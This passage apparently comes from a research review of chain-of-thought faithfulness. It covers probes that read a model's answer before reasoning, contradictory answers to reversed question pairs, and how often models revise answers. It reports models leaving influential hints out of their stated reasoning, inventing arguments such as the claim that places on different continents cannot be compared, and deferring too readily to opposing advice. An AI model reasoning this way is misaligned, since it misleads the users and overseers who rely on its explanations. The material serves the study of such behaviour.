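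A second probe predicted which option the hint had named. In one setting, where Qwen3-8B was given an expert's opinion as the hint, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The probe could also identify the hinted option at the end of traces in which the model had resisted the hint, so a model's activations can encode an option that it doesn't choose. They leave open whether any of these signals influence the answer.

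Reasoning models often mention hints while thinking. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 88% of the 10,506 responses influenced by a hint referred to it in the thinking. Most of those left it out of the answer shown to the user. Another 12% of the influenced responses mentioned it in neither place. The study detected references by keyword, so a reference to the hint was not necessarily an acknowledgement that it had mattered.

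### Asking the question in reverse

Rationalisation can also appear without a hint in the prompt. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. If a model's responses argue for "no" both times, they contradict each other, and comparing the two arguments shows what changed.

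For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that places on different continents cannot be compared in this way and again answered no, this time incorrectly.

The researchers built 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across that whole group of questions, and the errors went in the same direction. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

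| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The rates are lowest among the reasoning models, and the last row represents just two pairs. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates of 3.2–19.6%, which fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. More thinking did not always lower the rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when its thinking limit was raised from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. With the short limit, it often declined to answer for lack of information, but with the long one it sometimes made up reasons for a yes or a no.

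Arcuschin and colleagues accept that some contradictions could arise because rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls, and the answer then follows honestly from those facts. In a median of 52% of each model's unfaithful pairs, the facts changed but the form of argument stayed the same. In another 18%, the model argued differently from the same facts, which a difference in recall cannot explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that the model's leaning toward an answer was partly readable before the reasoning began.

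A contradictory pair does not require an answer that evidence cannot change. Over 200 attempts at each question about the river, Gemini answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% to the second. Suppose the remaining answers were all yes, and treat the frequencies as odds of 99 to 1 and 1.7 to 1. A head start of 13 to 1 for "no" would produce both, if the geographical evidence had a strength of 7.6 to 1 and favoured "no" in the first question and "yes" in the second:

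13 × 7.6 ≈ 99  and  13 / 7.6 ≈ 1.7

On this reading, the model has a starting-point bias towards "no" but weighs evidence for "yes" and "no" equally. The text is still misleading because it gives an argument about continents and omits the bias.

### From predictable to decided

A starting-point bias would make answers predictable in the probe experiments as well. Suppose that each question gives the running total x a starting point on the "yes" or the "no" side of zero, and that these starting points follow a normal distribution. The reasoning then adds normally distributed evidence that is unrelated to the starting point, and the sign of the total gives the answer. If a probe reads the starting point exactly, and ρ is the correlation between the starting point and the final total, then

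AUC = 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(ρ/√2)

share of leanings that the reasoning overturns = 1/2 − (1/π) arcsin ρ

| AUC before the reasoning | Share of leanings overturned |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 36% |
| 0.90 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 6% |

All the evidence is given full weight here, so an AUC of 0.9 is compatible with reasoning that reverses almost one in five initial leanings. In the tool-calling study, the probe's readings before the thinking and at its end agreed in just over 80% of cases, though some of the disagreements must be probe errors.

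A near-perfect AUC shows that the leaning usually survived the reasoning the model wrote, but not whether different reasoning could have changed it. Cox and colleagues tested this by replacing correct chains of thought with versions that implied the opposite answer without stating it. On the anachronism task, where the probe had been almost perfect, the models changed 52–78% of their answers, compared with 2–14% when three dots replaced the reasoning. The models did not need the reasoning to reach those answers, but contrary reasoning could still overturn them. Cox and colleagues call such answers "held defeasibly". On social questions, the contrary reasoning changed only 10–38% of answers.

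Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, may have observed a model reversing its initial leaning. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is the only sensible answer because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in ten. Jo used a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read Qwen3-8B's upcoming answer from its activations just before it gave that answer. In five of the six runs examined that ended in "drive", the reading was "walk". Nine of the ten correct answers came after extended thinking, which suggests that the thinking sometimes reversed the initial leaning. But six runs are very few, and the reading may have been wrong.

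A probe can also detect the option that the model is about to mention rather than the one it will choose. Han and colleagues trained probes on activations from just before Qwen3.5-4B first named an option that it would later reject. One probe identified that option 97% of the time, while another, trained on the final answer, was right only 22% of the time, close to chance. When they swapped in activations from before the model named a different option, the model named that option instead in 70% of cases, but its final answer almost never changed. With another model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming option, even before the text had mentioned any option. The problem does not affect every probe, but researchers have to check for it.

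*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* notes that a probe may find an answer the model would not give if it had to answer at that point, and that later computation may change the answer it would give. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes a case of this kind, in which the layout of the prompt inclines the model towards calling a tool and the meaning of the request then suppresses that inclination.

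Steering shows that a direction in the activations can change the answer, but not that the unsteered reasoning had no effect on the answer. In the diffusion model, a push at every token acts like a change in drift. The earlier example had a drift of 0.5 towards the correct answer. Adding a constant push of 1 the other way makes the net drift 0.5 towards the wrong answer, and the decision-maker then chooses wrongly 88.1% of the time while still weighing all the evidence in full. A strong enough push would therefore flip the answer under both balanced integration and rationalisation. A single push at the end of the prompt would better imitate an early leaning, because the later reasoning could still overcome it.

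An early answer does not make the reasoning unfaithful, since a model might reach an answer at once and then write out the considerations that led to it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) says explicitly that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning tended to leave the answer unchanged when the model's initial belief was strong, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when that belief was weak.

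### When the first guess and the reasoning disagree

If a model can lean toward an answer and still do real reasoning, a conflict between the two should leave traces in the text. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in three reasoning models. They made each model answer every question 64 times without thinking and compared the distribution of these first guesses with the answer the model reached after thinking.

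On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess before reasoning was right 3.3% of the time, while its answers after reasoning were right 76.7% of the time. The reasoning must have produced almost all of those correct answers. On problems this hard, however, a forced guess may not reflect a real leaning toward any answer.

Dang and colleagues then split the questions in half by how far the guesses lay from the final answer. The models wrote 21–43% more on the half with the larger conflict. They took about equally long to reach their first answer however large the conflict was, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the extra text. It came afterwards, when a model kept rechecking a derived answer that disagreed with its guess.

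To test whether the guess caused the rechecking, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on statements about how often a letter occurs in a word, then asked it to count the letters in the same word. As a control, they trained it on statements about other words.

| Training statements | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| False, about the same word | 455 | 83.4% |
| False, about other words | 356 | 89.5% |
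| True, about the same word | 412 | 76.6% |
| True, about other words | 601 | 67.0% |

The researchers used false statements for words on which the model's guesses had agreed with its reasoning, and true statements for words on which the two had conflicted, so only the rows within each pair are comparable. A planted false belief made the reasoning longer, and a true one made it shorter. The false belief also lowered accuracy somewhat, but the model still counted correctly 83.4% of the time, so its reasoning usually overrode the false belief.

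Dang and colleagues regard most of the additional rechecking as waste. When they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model produced its first answer, the text that followed was 31–53% shorter. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on the counting tasks and rose on the harder ones. They think rereading the question revives the first guess, and the model's attention to the question was indeed about four times as high just before it wrote a word such as "wait". But deleting the question also makes it harder to check an answer against it, which would shorten the text whether or not the model had made a guess.

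## How often reasoning models revise an answer and whether it helps

Researchers can find every answer in a chain of thought and count how often a later one differs from an earlier one, rather than cutting rechecks short as Dang and colleagues did. Such revisions are rare, but a low count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the earlier answers were wrong.

### Most rechecks keep the answer

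Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to go through each chain line by line and pick out every candidate answer. They then sorted the stretches between candidates, which they call reflections, by whether the answer changed and whether it was right before and after.

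More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised average accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 percentage points.

The models' first answers were right 62–89% of the time, and a sound check should leave a right answer unchanged, so these figures alone do not show rationalisation.

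Repeated checks also lower the percentage. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, Qwen3-8B produced an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace, or about 2,970 reflections overall. Its accuracy rose from 92.2% at the first candidate to 97.4% at the end, a net gain of 26 problems. If each of those took one corrective reflection, fewer than 1% of the reflections removed two thirds of the errors.

The share of wrong first answers that the later text corrects is therefore a more informative measure. The table calculates this share from Kang and colleagues' accuracy figures, after subtracting any right answers that the models changed to wrong ones.

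| Model | Problems | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of first errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2024 | 89.6% | 90.0% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 90.9% | 93.9% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-20b | AIME 2024 | 76.4% | 78.5% | 9% |

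Across all eight models, the later text removed 29–67% of first errors on MATH-500 but at most 9% on AIME 2024, which is much harder. This fits the checking explanation, since a recheck can catch an arithmetic slip on an easy problem but is less likely to catch a wrong approach that it repeats. Kang and colleagues found that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones, which they see as a poor use of effort. By this measure, though, reflection removes the largest share of errors on easy problems.

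Some of the gain on MATH-500 may be an artefact of extraction errors. People checked 426 of the extracted candidates and judged 6% to be wrong. If the extractor mistook an intermediate value for a first answer, the trace would seem to correct an error that was never made. Kang and colleagues got a more cautious estimate in a separate experiment, where they trained a detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as a candidate appeared. On MATH-500 this halved the length of the text, but accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, which more than doubled the error rate.

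Training seems to improve first answers more than revision. In one 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the gain from later reflection by 0.1. Training on more examples of successful corrections also did not make two small models better at correcting themselves. In the same study, the share of training traces containing a successful correction ranged from 0% to 100%, but the models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one about 4–6% of the time regardless.

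### Why traces with a change of approach look worse

Some revisions replace the whole approach to a problem. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) looked for these in more than a million traces. They trained three small models with reinforcement learning and tested them on MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle where the player slides cars around a grid to free one of them. They counted a "shift" only if the text contained a cue such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that the model had changed its plan. A shift could come before the model had any answer.

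Shifts occurred in 6.31% of traces. In the smallest model, which supplied most of the data, 2.57% of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44% of traces without one. The researchers conclude that shifts are a symptom of unstable reasoning rather than a way for models to correct themselves.

The difference between 2.57% and 16.44% mostly reflects which puzzles the shifts came from. About 83% of this model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved whether or not it shifted, so the results for each task are more useful.

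| Task (smallest model) | Traces with a shift | Right without a shift | Right with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Shifts also cluster on the harder problems within a task. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared traces of the same mathematics problem, the disadvantage of a shift shrank from 18 points to 8. For crosswords, the same comparison left no statistically significant difference.

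Comparing traces of the same problem still doesn't show that shifts do harm, because a model may be more likely to change its approach when an attempt is going badly. Suppose a model tries one problem 100 times and makes a mistake in 40 attempts. It detects 20 of the mistakes, changes its approach each time and reaches the right answer in six of those attempts. Attempts with a shift are right 30% of the time and attempts without one 75%, even though the shifts raised overall accuracy from 60% to 66%.

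The mathematics prompt also set a limit of 750 tokens. In Kang and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1-0528 used an average of 2,241 tokens to reach its first answer on MATH-500. A model that starts again may therefore run out of tokens before it finishes.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro got a better result when they prompted the reconsideration themselves. They ran the smallest model again with the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers going from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The gain was largest where the model had been most uncertain. Crosswords improved by only 0.45 points and Rush Hour by 0.01.

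The mathematics figures are less impressive as rates, because the second run corrected 23% of the wrong answers but also made 23% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The second run also gave the model another attempt and more tokens, so comparing the two runs does not separate the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of trying again.

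### Puzzles that call for a second reading

Mathematics may give a misleading idea of how often models revise their answers. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used rebus puzzles, in which pictures or the arrangement of letters stand for a phrase. For example, "stand" written above "I" means "I understand". Solving these puzzles often requires reinterpreting a clue.

An "Aha moment" here means that a model changed its answer, evidence or interpretation and gave a reason based on the clues. Models averaged 0.53 of these per rebus puzzle, compared with 0.32 per AIME 2024 problem and 0.03 per MATH-500 problem. The difference probably reflects both the type of task and the room for improvement. The eleven models in the main test solved only 14–57% of the rebus puzzles, whereas strong models get most MATH-500 problems right at the first attempt.

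For traces where both the first and last answers were visible, Guo and colleagues calculated the share of wrong first answers that the model corrected and the share of right first answers that it changed to wrong ones. The table shows five of the eleven models.

| Model | First answer right | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 58.4% |
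| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 10.5% | 3.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% |

All eleven models were more accurate in their final answers than in their first answers. MiniMax M3 improved even though it changed right answers to wrong ones at nearly three times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones, because nine in ten of its first answers were wrong. The counts may miss many revisions in models with little visible reasoning, since the recorded text averaged only 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 19,205 for Kimi K3.

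Depending on the model, 33–67% of the traces in which a model pointed out a conflict between its answer and the clues contained no effective revision afterwards. The model may have been rationalising its answer, or it may have failed to think of a better one.

To separate these explanations, the researchers selected points where a model had a wrong answer and had noticed a conflict. They let it continue either with its earlier reasoning or with only the puzzle and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict. Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer in 57% of 60 cases with the earlier reasoning and 25% without it. Qwen 3.8 Max did so in 48% of 44 cases with the earlier reasoning and 9% without it.

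The earlier text clearly kept the models from changing their answers, but removing it did much less to help them find the right one. The share of cases in which they reached the right answer rose from 10% to 18% for Qwen 3.7 Plus and from 11% to 16% for Qwen 3.8 Max. Most of the time, they replaced one wrong answer with another. The test also doesn't prove that the models had weighed the evidence unfairly, because the deleted text may have contained good reasons as well as bad ones. When the starting answer was right, deleting the earlier reasoning led to more errors.

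### The answer now and the answer at the end

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) measures the value of continuing from a particular point in a chain of thought, which revision counts don't show. It compares stop-now accuracy, the probability that the answer is right if the model stops at that point, with final accuracy, the probability that it is right if the model continues to the end. Stopping improves accuracy only when stop-now accuracy is higher.

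Their example has two chains of thought with the same forecast.

| | Right if it stops now | Right if it continues | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | 75% | 50% | Stop |
| Chain B | 25% | 50% | Continue |

A 50% forecast cannot distinguish these chains, however accurate it is. Many researchers train probes to predict whether a chain of thought will end with the right answer, but that prediction alone is not enough to decide whether the model should stop.

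Watching the forecast over time doesn't help either. An exact forecast of final accuracy is a martingale, so it has no predictable direction whether further reasoning improves the answer or spoils it. Stop-now accuracy can have one. Let πₜ be stop-now accuracy at step t, Φₜ final accuracy, and bₜ the change in stop-now accuracy that one would expect over the next step. When the model finishes, its current answer is its final answer, so the two probabilities must meet. The expected changes along the way have to close whatever gap there is now:

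πₜ − Φₜ = −E[bₜ + bₜ₊₁ + … | everything written so far]

In chain A, stop-now accuracy is 25 points above final accuracy, so it should fall by 25 points over the remaining steps. In chain B, it should rise by 25 points. The earlier diffusion example is similar to chain B but with a smaller gain, since accumulating more evidence raised the decision-maker's accuracy by about four points.

### How often continuing loses a right answer

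To measure the gap, Zhou and colleagues gave MATH-500 problems to a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a 4,096-token limit and forced it to answer every 512 tokens. In each trace with a correct forced answer in the first 2,048 tokens, they selected the first such point, regardless of how the trace ended. They let the model continue four times from each of the resulting 379 points and compared its final answers with the earlier correct answer.

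Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points, the model kept the right answer in all four continuations. It lost the answer in at least two continuations at 13 points, including three points where it lost the answer in all four.

The losses came mainly from a few problems. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended wrong, new continuations kept the right answer only 48% of the time, compared with 98% at the other points. When the researchers ran 367 of the harder problems eight times each, the ten worst problems accounted for 40% of the traces that had a right answer early and a wrong one at the end.

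The model already had a right answer at each of the 379 points, so continuing could only keep or lose it. The 3.6 points are therefore the loss from continuing when the model is already right, and don't include the gain from continuing when it is wrong. In the eight repeated runs, 100 of the 2,936 traces lost an early right answer, while 249 had no right answer in the first half of the token limit but finished with one.

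Some of the early right answers may also have been lucky. When the researchers sampled 16 immediate answers at each of the 12 troublesome points, only 80% were right. The token limit may have contributed too. In another test at those points, the model reached the limit in 85 of 96 continuations and had to answer before it had finished. But when the researchers gave the model four times as many tokens, the share of traces that lost an early right answer did not fall: it was 3.3%, compared with 2.5% when they cut the same traces at the old limit.

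### Why accuracy seems to fall with longer reasoning

Accuracy often appears to fall as reasoning gets longer, even if continuing seldom spoils an answer. Researchers usually plot the accuracy of forced answers among the traces still running at each length. Models tend to finish easy problems early with right answers, so the remaining traces are increasingly from hard problems.

For example, suppose four traces are running and three of them have the right answer. Two of those three then finish, leaving one right and one wrong, so accuracy on the graph falls from 75% to 50% although no answer has changed.

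Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects exactly. Let M(T) be accuracy at length T among the traces still running at T, and let T′ be a later length. Then

M(T′) − M(T) = change in the traces that are still running at T′ + change caused by other traces finishing

The first term compares the same traces at both lengths, so it measures how longer reasoning affects the answers. The second is the accuracy at T of the traces still running at T′, minus the accuracy at T of all traces running at T. The table adds up both terms between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens on MATH-500.

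| Model | Change on the graph | Change within the same traces | Change from traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen, 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen, 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek distilled Llama, 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

Traces that kept running improved in every case, even where the graph fell. The smallest model showed the same pattern on OlympiadBench, a harder benchmark. With the higher token limit, its continuing traces improved by 7.9 points, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

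These improvements show that later reasoning often replaces a wrong forced answer with a right one, but not how often a model overturns an answer it had settled on, because a wrong forced answer may come from an unfinished calculation. In another check, the researchers closed the model's thinking without asking for an answer, and in 69% of 160 cases it gave none within the next 220 tokens. At many of these points, the model had probably not yet settled on an answer.

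The researchers also calculated how much accuracy perfect stopping could add, using the answer key to stop each trace at the first point where the model had the right answer. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter one, and it saved 39% of the tokens. None of the practical stopping rules they tried improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Early stopping can greatly reduce the computation these models use, but it can correct few of their final answers.

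### Recovering from a false correction

Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when the model is steered away from a right answer. They chose 96 of the 379 points at random and found a suitable wrong answer for 90 of them. This was usually an answer the model had given on another attempt, and otherwise the right answer plus one. They then inserted an admission of error, written in the model's own voice, that ended with "the correct answer should be" and the wrong answer.

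| | Answer at once | After continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 32.2% | 93.6% |
| Inserted wrong answer | 64.4% | 5.0% |

Without the insertion, continuations from the same points reached the right answer 94.4% of the time, so the false correction had almost no lasting effect on accuracy. Inserting a statement that the answer was wrong, without naming an alternative, had little effect even at first. The model was right 91.7% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards, and 95.8% of the time when allowed to continue.

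In most cases, the model's reasoning after the inserted false correction led to a different final answer, so the model does not simply keep the latest answer in its text. Stopping it right after the false correction would have produced a wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

The test also reveals a weakness of forced answering, since a model made to answer just after a claim may repeat the claim without having accepted it. The same may have happened when Scalena and colleagues altered numbers late in the reasoning, because their model had no chance to continue reasoning and correct the error.

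It is less clear how the model recovered. It may have reworked the problem and found that the inserted answer was wrong. But its original derivation was still in the text, and it may have returned to its original answer because of a bias towards it. The false correction came with no argument, so even an unbiased model would have had little reason to believe it. A model that always went back to its earlier answer would have done just as well on this test, because the earlier answer was always right.

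To separate these explanations, researchers would need to insert true corrections where the model has a wrong answer. A model that weighs evidence should adopt a true correction more often than a false one, while a model that always returns to its earlier answer would reject both. The result also comes from one small model solving mathematics problems, where the model could check the inserted answer by redoing the calculation. Recovery may be harder when the false statement concerns a fact the model cannot work out.

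## Advice, hidden answers and false records after a first answer

A model may keep its first answer because the evidence supports it, or because the answer is already in its context. Researchers can separate these influences by asking the model to decide again in a new turn, where they can hide the first answer, add advice of known reliability, or replace the answer with one the model never gave.

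### Hiding a model's answer from it

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. They then repeated the question and told the model that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had also answered it. This adviser agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or gave no advice, shown as "xx". In half of the conditions, they also showed "xx" in place of the model's own first answer. The model then gave a final answer. Nature Machine Intelligence later published the study as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

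The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its verdict and accuracy. They could also hide the model's first answer from it by replacing one letter, while keeping their own record of the choice, because the model has only the text to go on. Hiding the answer would be impossible with people, who remember what they have just chosen.

Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions. The table shows the share of questions on which its final answer differed from its first. The figure for hidden answers without advice can be calculated from the other figures in its column.

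| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreeing | near 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

When the model's first answer was hidden and it got no advice, it was just answering the question again. It gave a different answer about 12% of the time because its sampling was random and the prompt had changed slightly. When the first answer was shown, these changes disappeared and opposing advice became less than half as effective.

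The researchers measured confidence using the model's next-token probabilities for "a" and "b", rescaled to match how often the model was right. Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 21 percentage points on average. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, meaning greater confidence in an option because one has chosen it. The rise is an error by the martingale test, because it is predictable and an answer drawn from the model's own knowledge adds no new information about a city.

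However, this measure of confidence is the probability that the model will write the same letter again. A model that tends to repeat its answers would show the same rise without becoming any surer of the latitude. Distinguishing repetition from greater confidence requires a separate measure of belief, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* comes closer to providing one. It compares three ways of obtaining confidence from six models, and reports that the models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

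Kumaran and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the model's bias toward its displayed first answer and found evidence against both. The first explanation was that the model copied the answer without considering the question. To test this, they gave it two numbers, asked which was even, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed this wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was displayed. The second explanation was that the model trusts anything written in the prompt over knowledge stored in its network. The bias was about as large when the cities were fictitious and the prompt listed all their latitudes.

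The bias depended on whose answer it was. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, Gemma departed from it 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is no clear difference. A rational decision-maker would be expected to show the reverse pattern, because another model's answer is new evidence, even if its accuracy is unknown, whereas Gemma's own earlier answer is not.

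It can make sense to trust one's own earlier answer after losing the evidence behind it, because the answer summarises that evidence. Gemma answered at once, so it had lost no evidence and could draw on the same knowledge again. A reasoning model may lose the reasoning behind its answer, because many systems discard the chain of thought after each turn and keep only the answer (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026, *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*). OpenAI's o1-preview, the only reasoning model in the advice experiment, changed 42.6% of its answers when they were hidden and 18.1% when they were visible. Some of that difference could be reasonable, since a visible answer may summarise reasoning the model no longer has.

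### How much advice should count

The stated accuracy of the adviser makes it possible to calculate how far a rational model should move. Let p be the model's confidence in its first answer and a the accuracy of an adviser who opposes it. If the first answer is right, the adviser disagrees with probability 1 − a, and if it is wrong, the adviser disagrees with probability a. By Bayes' rule,

new confidence = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

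If a model has confidence of 0.8 in its first answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the probability that the first answer is right is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63. The model should be less sure but keep its answer. It should keep the answer whenever its confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule after opposing advice, and 1.1 times as much after agreeing advice. In the example, confidence should drop by 0.17. A drop 2.58 times as large leaves it at 0.37, so the model switches to an answer that is probably wrong.

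These ratios exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of advice, because confidence that starts at 80% has more room to fall than to rise. Odds give a fairer comparison. Advice from a 70%-accurate adviser is evidence of 2.3 to 1, whether it agrees with the answer or opposes it. Applying the ratios to the example gives opposing advice a weight of about 7 to 1 and agreeing advice 2.6 to 1. Opposing advice still gets far more weight than it should, while agreeing advice gets about the right amount.

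The researchers also estimated how confident Gemma had to be to keep a hidden answer at least half the time when given opposing advice.

| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence at which a rational model keeps its answer | Confidence at which Gemma did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

On a question with two options, advice from an adviser who is right half the time carries no information and should have no influence. Gemma nevertheless gave up most answers in which it had less than 77% confidence, as if the advice favored the other option by more than 3 to 1. A gain bias can't explain this, because there is no evidence for it to multiply. Gemma seems to have been influenced by the mere fact that another model had named the other option, in addition to giving more weight to better advisers.

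Even when Gemma could see its first answer, it overweighted opposing advice by a factor of about two, once the researchers had subtracted the confidence boost from seeing the answer. This overweighting lowered its confidence, while seeing the answer raised it. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence was on average 30 points below the rational value when the answer was hidden, but 9 points above it when the answer was visible. A test that only compared final confidence with Bayes' rule in an ordinary conversation, where the answer is visible, could therefore miss two large biases that nearly cancel.

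They did not cancel out in every model. OpenAI's GPT-4o also gave too much weight to opposing advice, changing its answer in 83.8% of cases with such advice even when the answer was visible. o1-preview changed its answer in 36.2% of these cases, but the researchers tested it on only 150 questions per condition. They also could not compare its updates with Bayes' rule because they could not obtain its probabilities.

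Confident participants in Rollwage and colleagues' moving-dots experiments made the opposite error and hardly responded to evidence against their first choice. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models defer too readily because developers train them on human ratings, which can reward agreeing with others. But they note that simple deference should make a model give too much weight to agreeing advice as well, and Gemma did so only slightly. The comparison with people is also limited because the participants saw more of the evidence itself, while the models received another party's verdict. People might respond differently to a verdict. When Gemma saw its own answer and agreeing advice together, its confidence was usually above 90%, which left little room to detect a confirmation bias.

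Apart from o1-preview, the models also answered without extended reasoning, so the experiment shows little about how a model weighs objections that it writes itself. A model either knows a latitude or doesn't, whereas in the mathematics experiment where researchers inserted a false correction mid-reasoning, the model could redo the calculation and usually recovered.

### Reasons for choices people never made

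Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a false record of its own choice by replacing the right even number with a wrong one. Psychologists have studied how people respond to false records of their choices, following earlier work on how people explain their real ones.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reviews both lines of research. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead described differences in the stockings. Their explanations were unfaithful in the sense used for chains of thought, because they left out the factor that had influenced the choice and cited differences that did not exist.

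Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked participants to choose between two faces, then falsified the record of the choice by secretly swapping the chosen face for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Later studies found that participants carried the false preference into new choices.

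Wu repeated the experiment with text. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI-written responses and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as their selection, with a request for their reasons. They pointed out the swap in 9% of the 200 cases.

One participant had chosen a response that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The response swapped in for it wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Such replies were not typical. Language models sorted the written reasons, and Wu checked the results by hand.

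| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match to either | 35.5% |

Reasons that fit the swapped response are the clearest cases of rationalisation, because they cannot have produced the original choice. Participants more often wrote reasons that fitted the response they had chosen, so they must have kept some memory of it even though they didn't object. Others may have noticed the swap and said nothing, perhaps because they took it for a fault in the website. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% rate of no objection is therefore an upper limit on how often people failed to notice the swap.

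### Telling a model that it chose the other option

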